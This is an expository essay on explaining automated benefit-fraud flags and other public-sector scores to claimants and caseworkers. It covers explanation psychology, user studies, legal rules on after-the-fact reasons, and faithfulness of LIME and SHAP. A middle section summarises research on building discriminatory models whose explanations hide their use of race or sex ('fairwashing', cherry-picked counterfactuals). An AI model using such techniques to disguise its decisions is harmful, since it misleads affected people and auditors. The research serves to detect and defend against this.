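People also expect to hear one or two causes, and they tend to pick the unusual ones. Miller's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. The explosion needed both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but "faulty seals" is the better explanation because there is oxygen at every launch. In Ms A's rule, the 20 points that every claim starts with are like the oxygen. She would expect to hear about her two moves and her conflicting income records, because those are unusual.

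A good explanation also depends on what the listener already knows. In one experiment Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner. They gave different causes depending on whether they believed the partner knew about George or about the circumstances of the fight. Ms A knows she has moved twice, but not that the office counts those moves. Her caseworker, who knows the benefit rules, may not know where a particular figure came from.

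Statistics are a poor substitute for causes in an explanation. A student who asks why she got 50 per cent in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got the same mark. Ms A would probably be just as dissatisfied to read in a letter that claims like hers contain errors more often than average.

All this describes which explanations people prefer, and their preferences can mislead them. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, participants tended to explain a patient's symptoms by a single disease, even when given figures showing that a combination of diseases was more likely. People also more readily accept explanations that fit their existing beliefs. Miller suggests that simpler explanations may build more trust than likelier ones. That may well be true, but an office that chose its explanations on this basis would gain trust it didn't deserve.

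### Short reasons and complete ones

A justification that gives only one or two causes can fail the next-step test. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family whose application for American public housing fails for two independent reasons: it has more than $100,000 in assets, and it owns a home it could live in. A language model with access to the rules and the application cited only the assets. That reason was correct, but if the family brings its assets below the limit and reapplies, the authority will refuse it again because of the home.

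An applicant who is told one true reason for a refusal may still not know enough to change the result. Arunkumar calculated how often this can happen by checking every combination of facts in simplified versions of several rule systems. In the version of the US food assistance rules, 3,108 combinations lead to a refusal, and 2,176 of them involve two or more separate reasons. In 95 per cent of those 2,176, no single true reason would tell applicants enough to change the result. Real refusals may involve multiple reasons less often, because the calculation gives common and rare combinations equal weight.

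Ms A would need to correct only one of her two facts, but a claimant with three moves, conflicting income records and two missed appointments would score 110 points. If the office mentioned only the income records, this person could clear them up and still have 85 points. Some applicants are ruled out by facts that nobody could reasonably be expected to change. In the public housing rules, such facts appear in 86 per cent of the combinations with several reasons for refusal. An honest letter can then only suggest challenging the facts or the rule.

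Miller recounts an experiment in which Kulesza and colleagues compared explanations of song recommendations that varied in correctness and in how many of the underlying causes they covered. Participants understood the system most accurately when explanations were both correct and complete, but these explanations took more effort. They liked correct but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification when they got them. Kulesza and colleagues concluded that explanations should be correct and complete without being overwhelming, and Miller notes that the last requirement is in tension with the other two. A workable compromise for a decision letter is to state only the condition that put this person on the list, as Rudin proposes, or all such conditions if several applied.

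### How well the public understands a simple model

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 199 online participants could learn how a university admissions program worked. About 70 per cent knew little or nothing about algorithms. The program added up 15 weighted attributes, such as test scores, and sorted applicants into four groups from strong reject to strong accept. It was the same kind of model as Ms A's rule, but longer.

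A control group saw only a list of the attributes. The other participants saw one of four explanations, which were either white-box or black-box and either interactive or static. The white-box versions included a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up to the decision, while the black-box versions showed only an applicant's attributes and the result. In the interactive versions, participants could change an applicant's attributes and see the effect on the decision, while in the static versions they could only browse a fixed set of applicants.

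All participants then answered twelve questions. Some were about what the program would decide for a new applicant, and others were about which of several changes would help an applicant most. Cheng and colleagues hid attribute names in a few questions so that participants could not rely on what they already believed about good grades.

| Explanation | Correct answers (of 12) | Minutes spent | Felt understanding (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
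|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Static, black-box | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Static, white-box | 6.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Interactive, black-box | 6.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Interactive, white-box | 7.5 | 11.9 | 5.4 | 4.5 |

On average, interaction added about two correct answers and the bar chart about one. Interaction also took almost five minutes longer. Even the best group got more than a third of the questions wrong, though specialists would call the model interpretable. Participants given only a list of attributes did little better than guessing.

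The bar chart helped people answer the questions but didn't make them feel that they understood more. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it may have made them aware of how complicated the program was. So people can underrate their understanding as well as overrate it, which is another reason for an office to test its readers instead of asking them how well they understand.

None of the explanations changed trust. In their written comments, some participants said they were uneasy about a machine making the final decision. Others wanted a person who would consider exceptions or hear their case face to face. A clearer chart would not address any of these objections. The result is only weak evidence against premise 4, that trust rises in response to reasons, because nobody in the experiment was waiting for a decision about themselves.

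The benefit of interaction may not carry over to other settings. Schmude and colleagues report that a later study by Bove and colleagues, on car insurance, found that interactive explanations had the opposite effect. They also cite a survey by Bertrand and colleagues in which SHAP explanations of a financial adviser program did not improve users' understanding. A benefit office could offer an interactive calculator on its website, but it should not count on claimants learning the rule from it.

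### What affected people ask

Policy texts give an office little help with what to put in a letter. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of public-sector AI regulation, notes that many of these texts call for explanations without specifying whether to explain the whole system or the single decision, or whether to do so before or after the decision is made.

Schmude and colleagues let participants, rather than the researchers, ask the questions, and they asked almost 390 before voting on whether to adopt the system. Those who discussed the job-prediction program wanted to know which facts about people it considered, how much each one counted and why. They also asked what the employment agency hoped to achieve, how the program would affect conversations between counsellors and job-seekers, and whether anyone could correct or appeal a result. Many of the more technical questions, such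 as those about training data, came up only after the interviewer handed out a list of examples.

Participants who thought a system was risky asked more about the intentions behind it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. Ms A, who may lose her income, is likely to be in the first group. One job-seeker doubted that the system was worth understanding, because it served the agency's interests. A letter that explained only the calculation would not address that doubt. But the study was small, and someone who has just received a fraud letter will probably ask more urgent questions than someone voting on a proposal.

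*Moving beyond clear and simple to reach overwhelmed users* (Waterfield, 2026), a content designer's account on a Scottish Government blog, describes work to improve Social Security Scotland's decision letters. Recipients urgently want to know whether they have qualified, how much they will get and what happens next, but the agency's long, formal letters left some of them unsure what it had decided. In the first five seconds, they saw a bright pink box with the words "Notice of determination". The US Department of Labor also rewrote sample notices about refusals, overpayments and appeals, because confusing or legalistic notices cause claimants undue stress.

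Offices can check the wording of letters with a formula. The US Social Security Administration's *Notice Readability* (2025), a chapter of its staff manual, covers the Flesch-Kincaid test, which estimates the school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The test is good at detecting long sentences and words, but it doesn't measure content. "We picked your claim because it was on the list" has ten words and eleven syllables, which gives a grade of 1.3. That is easy enough for a six-year-old to read, but Ms A would learn nothing from it.

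### What caseworkers do with a score

Caseworkers can be as uncertain as claimants about what a score means, even though they see far more cases. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams decided whether to investigate 207 reports of child abuse or neglect. Some teams, chosen at random, could also look at a score from 1 to 20, which a program calculated from 460 predictors in child-welfare and public-benefit records. The score estimated the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The risk was below 5 per cent for scores under 9 and reached 35 per cent at a score of 20. These teams looked at the score after they had discussed the report and formed a view.

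If a very high or low score matched the workers' view, they accepted it without question. They ignored scores in the middle. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another found such scores useless. The screen also showed the percentage risk for each score, which could have given the 12 a meaning, but the teams discussed only the score.

When a score contradicted their view, workers looked for something wrong with the score. They said that the program relied too heavily on a family's history, gave too much weight to particular factors such as alcohol, or lacked context, such as the fact that a family was already seeing a social worker. Their criticism was often reasonable, because the program used no information from the current report. At other times they misunderstood the program. Some assumed that it counted parents' criminal records, which it did not, and one expected a low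 score because the family's only history was a drink-driving charge. A high score led a team to change its decision in only two cases, and Eiermann and colleagues found no statistical association between scores and decisions.

The workers' three hours of training did not cover the technical details, and some admitted that they had not read the materials or did not know which records went into the score. Without that knowledge, they could not tell whether an objection was sound. Eiermann and colleagues caution that they studied a single county soon after it began using the tool, and that the workers knew about the cameras.

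Scores can have a larger effect than this. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score alongside the usual case records. Here too, the extreme scores mattered most. Access to the score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment. The supervisors may have been more open to the score because they saw it with the records, whereas the Colorado teams had already made up their minds.

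Even a caseworker who wants to use a score needs to know how to combine it with their clinical judgement. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* quotes Feely, a researcher who studied another child-welfare risk tool and found that workers received "a hard number" without this guidance. Ms A's caseworker has the same problem with her score of 75, which is barely above the threshold.

The caseworker's version of a justification should therefore contain three things that Ms A can mostly do without. The first is the source and date of every entry, because offices cannot rely on experienced staff to sense when the data are wrong. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) studied a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania where a glitch had corrupted some risk scores, and found no evidence that more experienced workers were better at compensating.

 

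A justification can also list relevant facts that the program has no data on, so that caseworkers don't have to guess as the Colorado teams did. Finally, it can state how often similar flags have led to nothing, even though people dislike statistics as reasons. Ms A has some use for this figure too. As Huang and Grote point out, information about a model's uncertainty is not really an explanation, but it can help someone argue that a decision should be overturned.

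### One flag, two notices

Suppose that Ms A declared earnings of €1,400 for March, and that her employer reported the month's wages twice, which made €2,800. Her notice could read:

> We are checking your claim and will keep paying you while we do this. You told us that you earned €1,400 in March, but your employer reported €2,800. Please send us your March payslip by 19 June. If it shows €1,400, we will correct our records and close the check. Our computer system listed your claim because these two figures differ and because you have moved house twice in the past two years. Neither reason alone would have been enough. Ms B, who handles your claim, then decided to ask you about your earnings. You did nothing wrong by moving, and most checks like this one find no problem. If any of these facts is wrong, or if you think we should not be checking your claim, please call Ms B.

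Ms B would have received this version before she decided what to do:

| Entry | Value | Source and date | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | Same for every claim | Scoring rule | 20 |
| Address changes in two years | 2 | Claimant's reports, 11 September and 4 February | 30 |
| Income records for March | Declared €1,400; reported €2,800 | Claimant's form, 2 April; tax authority file, 28 April | 25 |
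| Missed appointments | 0 | Office calendar, 1 June | 0 |
| Total | Threshold for listing: 70 | Calculated 1 June | 75 |

> The score would be 50 if the income records agreed, and 60 with one address change fewer.
>
> The system has no data on payslips, on reasons for moving, or on corrections that employers made after 28 April.
>
> Of the last 200 claims that scored between 70 and 79, investigators found fraud in 12, an honest mistake by the claimant in 38, and no problem in 150.
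>
> Your decision (investigate, ask the claimant, or drop) and your reason:

The notice to Ms A, the claimant, opens with what is happening and what she has to do, because that is what people want to know from an official letter. The notice to Ms B, the caseworker, opens with the evidence, because the office has not acted yet and she has to decide whether it should. Ms A wants to know why the office picked her claim over other people's, while Ms B wants to know why she should pursue this claim rather than drop it.

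Both notices give the two wage figures, so either reader could notice that one is exactly double the other. Only Ms B's notice gives the figures' sources and dates, because she can ask the tax authority for a newer file, while Ms A has the payslip at home.

The points appear only in Ms B's version. Ms A can see that both facts were necessary, but not that four moves alone would also put someone on the list, so she would do worse on the prediction test. Leaving the points out keeps Ms A's letter short, and she does not need them to clear up the March figures. The office could link to the full rule for claimants who want it.

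Ms B, the caseworker, gets the full record of similar flags, while Ms A gets one sentence drawn from it. Only 12 of 200 such claims involved fraud, so Ms B has good grounds to ask for a payslip before she opens a fraud investigation. That is why this letter is milder than the one Ms A originally received. Ms B's version also has a space for her to record why she acted on the flag, so that whoever writes to Ms A doesn't have to guess.

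Neither notice explains why the office treats moving house as a warning sign. The office should give the reason in both notices, or stop counting moves if it has no good reason. It should also test both notices before using them. It could put a doubled wage into some sample files, give them to claimants and caseworkers, and count how many people spot it.

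## When the stated reasons are not the real ones: officials and scoring models

Ms A can understand the notice above perfectly and still not be able to tell whether its reasons are true. Premise 2 of the argument, that a justification gives the real reasons for a decision, depends on faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines this as how accurately an explanation reflects a model's behaviour for a particular input.

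### Testing a stated reason

The simplest test of an explanation's faithfulness is to change only the factor it names and see whether the decision changes. Ms A's notice passes, because changing either fact it names would have kept her off the list. If the office had blamed a missing phone number, the notice would have failed, because adding the number would have left her score at 75.

The test can miss a real reason when the other factors are enough to produce the same decision without it. The claimant with 110 points in the previous section would stay on the list after clearing up the income records, even though those records had raised the score. Tracking the score as well as the decision, and changing several factors together, helps reveal such reasons.

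A reason can be plausible without being faithful to how the program scored the claim. "Your earnings figures differ" sounds right, but it is unfaithful if the program gives the earnings gap almost no weight. Now suppose an office's scanner drops the phone number from paper forms, and the program has learned to add points when the number is missing. "We listed your claim because you applied on paper" sounds absurd, but it is faithful, and an office that dismissed it would never find the fault. Ms A can judge on her own whether a reason is plausible, but she needs access to the program, or help from someone who has it, to judge whether it is faithful.

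A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method after the decision. It may still be true, just as an investigator can correctly establish the cause of a crash weeks later. A rationalisation gives a plausible reason for a decision that something else caused, so it is false about the cause no matter when it is written. A caseworker could write one into the file on the day of the decision.

### Officials who are wrong about their own reasons

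Ms B, the caseworker, also has to give a reason for acting on the flag, and she might sincerely give the wrong one. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone said it hadn't.

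In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean" and "moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across all the questions, learning the related pair raised the rate of the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

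Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the causes of their judgements rather than observe them. Like an onlooker, they rely on common beliefs about what leads people to make such choices. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, who reviewed this research in 2014, were not convinced by the stocking experiment. They argued that people probably inspected the pairs from left to right and compared their quality as they went, so position may have influenced them only through the order of the comparisons. "Quality" would then be a fair description of what they were judging.

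The choice-blindness experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) is harder to explain away. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. In some trials they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three trials per person they used sleight of hand to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13 per cent of those three trials, and in no more than 26 per cent when later reports of suspicion were included. They defended choices they had not made with as much detail and confidence as their real ones. One participant praised the earrings of the woman in the swapped photograph, although the woman originally chosen wore none.

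Confidence and detail are therefore poor evidence that a reason is the real one. It is uncertain how often caseworkers make this mistake, because someone picking a face has no rules or file to consult, while Ms B can reread both. An office cannot have Ms B make the same decision afresh with one fact changed, but it can give caseworkers pairs of sample files that differ only in the number of house moves and compare their decisions. This would show whether moves influence staff in general, but not what influenced Ms B in this case.

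### Reasons that arrive after the decision

In the United States, a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds on which the agency acted, not on reasons offered later. The rule comes from the Supreme Court's 1943 decision in *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp*. Managers of a holding company had bought shares in it during its reorganisation, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to treat those shares like the others. The Commission relied on principles that it believed earlier courts had established. The justices found that those principles did not support the order, and that it did not matter that the Commission might have made other findings that did.

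The U.S. Supreme Court (1943) added that it was not asking agencies to justify themselves in any particular manner, and it did not forbid them to reach the same result again. The Commission reconsidered and, as the Court put it in 1947, "recast its rationale, and reached the same result". The Court upheld the order this time.

An agency whose decision is challenged has an incentive to defend it with the best argument available, even if nobody had that argument in mind when the decision was made. In a 2020 case about protecting young immigrants from deportation, the Supreme Court said that the rule against justifying decisions with reasons devised later keeps agencies accountable and assures people that official reasons are not just convenient positions for a lawsuit.

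English courts reach a similar result. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), a council refused to house a family and wrote that it was not satisfied they had suffered the harassment they described. Once the family went to court, the responsible officer said instead that they could reasonably have stayed where they were. The Court of Appeal rejected the new reason. Officials may use later evidence to clarify their reasons and, in exceptional cases, to correct or add to them, for example after a typing error, but they may not replace them. In a 2001 case brought by a student against Chelsea College of Art, the High Court asked whether the later reasons were consistent with the earlier ones, whether they were clearly the original reasons, and whether there was a real risk that someone had composed them afterwards to support the decision.

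Courts are less strict about the reasons other institutions give. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds Congress never stated, and that an appeal court may affirm a judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons. This weakens the comparison Babic and colleagues draw between an automated system and a trial judge whose reasons come before an appeal court. Ms A's benefit office is an agency, and American law is stricter about the reasons agencies give.

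However, the rule only ties an agency to the grounds in its record, and officials can put a rationalisation there from the start. American courts seldom ask what officials were really thinking, but the Supreme Court did in 2019. It rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the commerce secretary had wanted the question first and looked for a reason later.

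For an automated decision, then, it matters less when an explanation is given than whether it describes the original ground. If the office reran the original program on Ms A's original data during her appeal and reported what drove the score, it would be giving late evidence of that ground. If its lawyers argued that she had also missed a reporting deadline, which neither the program nor Ms B had considered, they would be offering a new ground. The office can rerun the program this way only if it keeps a copy of the program and the data as they were on the day of the decision.

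### How an approximation can name the wrong factor

Even an honest office with a complete archive can send out an unfaithful reason if it relies on a local approximation such as LIME. Suppose another office's program starts every claim at 20 points, adds 55 for anyone with two or more address changes, and adds 2 for every €100 by which declared and reported earnings differ. The threshold is 70. Mr C has moved four times and his earnings figures differ by €100, so he scores 77. The explanation then goes wrong in four steps:

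1. The method creates copies of Mr C's file with small changes, giving him three, four or five moves and an earnings gap of €0, €100 or €200.
2. The program gives these copies 75, 77 or 79 points. Only the gap makes a difference, because every copy still has at least two moves.
3. The method fits a formula to the results, which comes out as 75 points, plus 2 for every €100 of the gap, plus 0 for every move.
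4. The office sees that only the gap has any weight and tells Mr C that his earnings figures put him on the list.

The formula fits all nine copies perfectly, but the letter still fails the test. Without the earnings gap, Mr C would score 75 and stay on the list, but if he had never moved, he would score 22. The formula's fixed starting number includes the 55 points for moving, and the letter does not explain that number.

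*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) explains a pattern in real models the same way. It compared explanations before and after grouping people's exact ages into bands. With SHAP, the weight given to age tended to change more when the prediction changed more, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.76. With LIME, the correlation was about 0.10, as one would expect if the fixed number absorbs shifts in the overall level.

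Shapley values would have given Mr C a better explanation. If one claimant in ten has moved at least twice and the average earnings gap is €50, the average score is 26.5. Mr C's moves then add 49.5 points to that average, and his earnings gap adds 1. As with Ms A, a different comparison group would change these figures.

### Making a discriminatory program look harmless

Mr C's office made a mistake, but an organisation can also mislead people on purpose. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They built programs that decided purely by race or sex, but designed them so that the explanations would point to other factors. They used real data sets, one of which described 6,172 defendants in Florida. For the defendants, LIME ranked an irrelevant and harmless factor first in every test case. SHAP was fooled less consistently, with race losing the top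 position in 84 per cent of cases when there was one decoy factor and 67 per cent when there were two. SHAP was harder to fool because the shares it assigns to the factors must add up to the difference between the person's score and the average.

LIME and SHAP learn about a program from its answers on artificial files, and those answers may not match its decisions about real people. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against attacks that exploit this mismatch. Still, if a program's owner had a reason to hide its use of race, a clean result from LIME or SHAP is weak evidence that the program ignores race.

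An organisation can also leave the program alone and manipulate only the explanation. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) coined the title term for promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. Their algorithm searches for short lists of rules that mostly agree with an unfair program but treat groups more equally. On American census data, the unfair program's rate of high-income predictions differed by 13 percentage points between men and women in the group asking for an explanation. The algorithm found a list that matched 91 per cent of the program's predictions with a difference of only 6 points. On data about reoffending, the match was 75 per cent, and the racial difference fell from 17 points to 8.

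Explaining one decision at a time was even easier. Aïvodji and colleagues took 2,634 women who had received an unfavourable prediction and whose closest matches in the data showed unequal treatment. For each woman, the search found a rule list that gave her the same result as the program but treated the men and women among her closest matches identically.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) showed in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that such explanations also work for people outside the original group, so they can still fit if more people join the complaint. They can also carry over to other programs, and both properties make them difficult to detect. Aïvodji and colleagues suggest measuring how much unfairness varies among all the explanations that fit a program well. If it varies a lot, one fair-looking explanation is very weak evidence that the program is fair.

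Someone can mislead even with true reasons. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice asks Bob why his model refused her a loan. He replies that she would have been accepted with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and gets the loan. Bob does not mention that she would also have been accepted if she were a man, although he claims to prefer explanations that change as few facts as possible. His answer is faithful, because changing the factors he named does change the decision, but this does not protect Alice from selective disclosure.

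Hinns and colleagues examined whether an auditor could catch Bob. They generated counterfactuals for census data, avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status, and said only that they preferred explanations with few changes. The first ten cases looked consistent with that preference, but a check of a hundred found eight in which a shorter explanation had been available. Auditors without the exact settings would find the hidden preference harder to detect, because the search involves chance. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the searches that avoided sensitive facts gave shorter explanations on average than the unrestricted ones. Bob could also look at all the explanations first and then state whichever preference favoured the one he liked.

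Hinns and colleagues therefore expect more from reproducible, standardised procedures than from detection. A benefit office could follow this advice by publishing its method for selecting reasons before it has any cases to explain, and by keeping every explanation it generates.

### When explanation methods disagree

People who work with these methods are used to getting conflicting answers, as Mr C's office would from LIME and SHAP. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They worried when the methods picked different top factors, ranked them differently, or disagreed about whether a factor counted for or against someone. One recalled two explanations of a loan refusal that disagreed about whether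 a bankruptcy had contributed to it. The data scientists did not expect the numbers to match, because the methods use different scales.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement tended to grow with the number of inputs and the complexity of the model, although LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images. In a separate survey, the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

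Some of these conflicts are only apparent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two methods is correct, because they calculate different quantities. In Mr C's case, LIME describes the effect of small changes to his file, while Shapley values describe how he differs from other claimants. Someone who asks "why me?" usually isn't asking about the effect of small changes. Sarpong and Commey trace the differences between methods to five choices, including the comparison group and the range of altered cases, and offer a ten-item checklist for reporting them. An office that filled it in would at least know which quantity its letter reports.

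Others treat disagreement between methods as a warning. *XALIGN* (2026) shows the results of several methods together so that analysts can look more closely where they conflict. The paper treats agreement as a practical sign of robustness, but not as proof that the model has learned a correct relationship. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that the methods agree more. This may make explanations more stable, but two methods can agree on the wrong factor, so the office would still have to change that factor and see whether the score changes.

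Using a single explanation method does not guarantee consistent reasons either. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to different models and found that models with matching predictions can still receive different explanations. An office that replaced one type of model with another might flag the same people but have to give them different reasons.

### When measures of faithfulness disagree

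Measuring which explanation is more faithful may not resolve such conflicts, because the measures conflict too. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls without the factors that an explanation names, and a large fall counts in the explanation's favour. Sufficiency measures how much the score falls with only those factors, and a small fall counts in its favour.

Suppose a program starts each claimant at 20 points. It adds 50 if the claimant has moved twice or has conflicting income records, and still adds only 50 if both are true. It adds another 15 for a missed appointment. All three apply to Ms D, so she scores 85.

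| Reason in the letter | Score without this factor | Score with only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Income records | 85 | 70 |
| Missed appointment | 70 | 35 |

The missed appointment is the better reason when judged by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the score by 15 points, while removing the income records changes nothing. The income records are better on sufficiency, since they alone would have taken Ms D's score to 70. If the threshold is 70, no single correction would get her off the list, so both reasons would fail the simple test from the start of this section.

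Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures and a third, which checks how well an attribution predicts changes in the score, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They rewrite eight measures in a common form to show that the measures differ in which altered cases they compare, which responses they count in an explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. They conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement that leaves these details open. Anyone who uses a measure has to choose the details and justify that choice by the explanation's purpose.

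Shanklin and colleagues apply this to American credit refusals. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using the Shapley method to divide the difference between a refused applicant's score and an approved applicant's among the factors in the score, then listing the factors with the largest shares as the reasons for refusal. Shanklin and colleagues approve of comparing the applicant with someone just above the approval line, since the notice should explain why this applicant fell short. They are less sure about using the shares to choose the reasons. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to a risk score but add nothing separately, while late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method gives credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. If the figure for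 credit use is wrong, correcting it would remove the whole 4, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a replacement rule, because changing one factor at a time fails in cases like Ms D's. For a benefit office, the letter's purpose considerably narrows the choice of which facts to mention. If the letter is meant to help people find errors, it should mention the facts that would have changed the result, alone or together, had they been wrong.

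### Should post-hoc explanations justify public decisions?

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that explanations produced after a decision should not be relied on, at least where those giving and receiving them want different things. Developers debugging their own program want true explanations, but a bank that refuses a loan wants one that the applicant cannot use against it.

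A benefit office has less reason than a bank to mislead people, since it has a legal duty to pay the right people and gains little from a mistaken investigation. It also has to keep explaining its decisions for years, which on Bordt and colleagues' account gives it some incentive to be truthful. But the office avoids work and embarrassment when nobody appeals, and Ms A may only ever see one letter. The office's interests conflict much less with those of its own caseworker, so the argument applies less strongly to the notice that Ms B receives.

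Bordt and colleagues hold that an explanation can support trust in a decision, or a challenge to it, only if the explanation is true. This is hard to dispute, because if Mr C's earnings were not the real reason he was on the list, he could clear them up and still stay on it.

They then claim that a complicated program generally has no single true reason for a decision, so the provider can choose among many by picking the explanation method, its settings or the comparison group. They show four methods explaining one person's prediction, in which SHAP and DiCE give the largest weight to different inputs. They are right that the way a score is divided among inputs depends on the method, but some statements about a program do not. For example, anyone who reruns the program with Mr C's earnings figures in agreement will find that he stays on the list.

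Work on fairwashing and cherry-picking supports the last premise, that outsiders cannot detect a self-serving choice. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) go further in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, where they argue that post-hoc methods are structurally incapable of certifying that a model's reasoning is fair. Their argument is strongest against methods that can only query a program from outside. An auditor who has the code and the original data can establish much more, but Hinns and colleagues found that even such an auditor cannot establish which explanations the office generated and discarded.

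Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to leave such discretion to the owners of black boxes has to forbid them and favour interpretable models. But an office can describe an interpretable model selectively too. Ms A's rule is a simple sum, and the office could still tell every claimant about income records and none about house moves. Simplicity helps only if the office also publishes the rule, because then Ms A can catch the omission.

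An approximation with a known error can still inform an analyst who is looking for faults across thousands of files and can tolerate some wrong explanations. But Ms A has only one file and, as Rudin points out, cannot tell whether its explanation is wrong. Even a good fit to cases like hers would not show that the explanation is right, since Mr C's fitted perfectly and was still wrong. The office can check the sentence it wants to send by changing the facts and rerunning the program, so it has no excuse for sending an unchecked approximation.

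The argument therefore rules out copying LIME or SHAP output into a letter, but not using a post-hoc statement once the office has checked it. Even a checked statement only explains the decision, which still needs the legal justification that Górski asks for.

If an office cannot establish why its program listed someone, it can still decide again, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did after losing its case in 1943. Ms B could put the score aside, compare the two wage figures under the benefit rules, and record the difference between them as her reason for asking questions. The difference would be her real reason if she would have dropped the matter had the figures agreed. The office would still owe Ms A a true account of how her file reached Ms B.

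## Reasons written by language models

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Ms B could use one to produce reasons for a decision she had made without any. If she pasted in Ms A's file and asked why the office should investigate, the model would probably generate a paragraph citing the gap between the two March wage figures and the two moves within five months. If she then asked why the office should drop the matter, it would probably generate one based on €2,800 being exactly twice €1,400, which suggests a payroll error. Either paragraph would fit the file without telling Ms A why the office acted.

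The methods in the earlier sections can also mislead, but each starts from the scoring program. An office can pick a poor comparison group for its Shapley values, yet it still has to run the program to get them. A language model can write a fluent reason without using the calculation it describes. Placebo explanations used to be fairly easy to spot because every claimant received the same sentence, whereas a language model can work Ms A's wages and addresses into a sentence that is just as uninformative. Fluent writing adds only to an explanation's plausibility, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates from its usefulness and faithfulness.

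### Three uses in a public office

An office might use a language model to put a scoring program's result into words, to draft reasons for an official who has already decided, or to make and explain the decision. The reasons have to match the scoring program's calculation in the first case, the official's own grounds in the second, and the language model's internal processing in the third.

A scoring program's result is the easiest to check. If the office gives a language model the table of Ms A's 75 points and asks for a short letter, the model might leave out the house moves, or write that she was listed "mainly" because of her wages when the moves carried more points. It might also add that people who often move tend to hide a partner's income, which appears nowhere in the rule. The last mistake is the most dangerous, because readers want to know why moving counts and the invented sentence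 seems to explain it. The office can catch all three by comparing the letter with the table and rerunning the scoring program with the named facts changed. Sun builds the text on highlight explanations, which mark the parts of the input that counted most. For a rule as short as Ms A's, a fixed template would be enough and could not invent reasons. A language model is more useful when a claimant needs the letter in another language or has follow-up questions.

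Using a language model to draft reasons for an official who has already decided has caused trouble in court. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) describes a Quebec judge's use of AI to write a judgment. The newspaper *La Presse* reported in March 2026 that the judgment cited case law that did not exist. Quebec's courts responded with joint guidelines that let judges use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, and to find information in a specified set of sources. Judges may not use it to analyse facts, assess evidence, determine the outcome or draft the reasons. Courts elsewhere allow more. *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), a post on the Legal Theory Blog, carries the abstract of an article about judicial systems that are adopting AI for tasks up to and including sentencing recommendations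 and draft judgments. The article examines whether a court's duty to give reasons limits such uses of AI. Comparable reports about benefit offices are hard to find.

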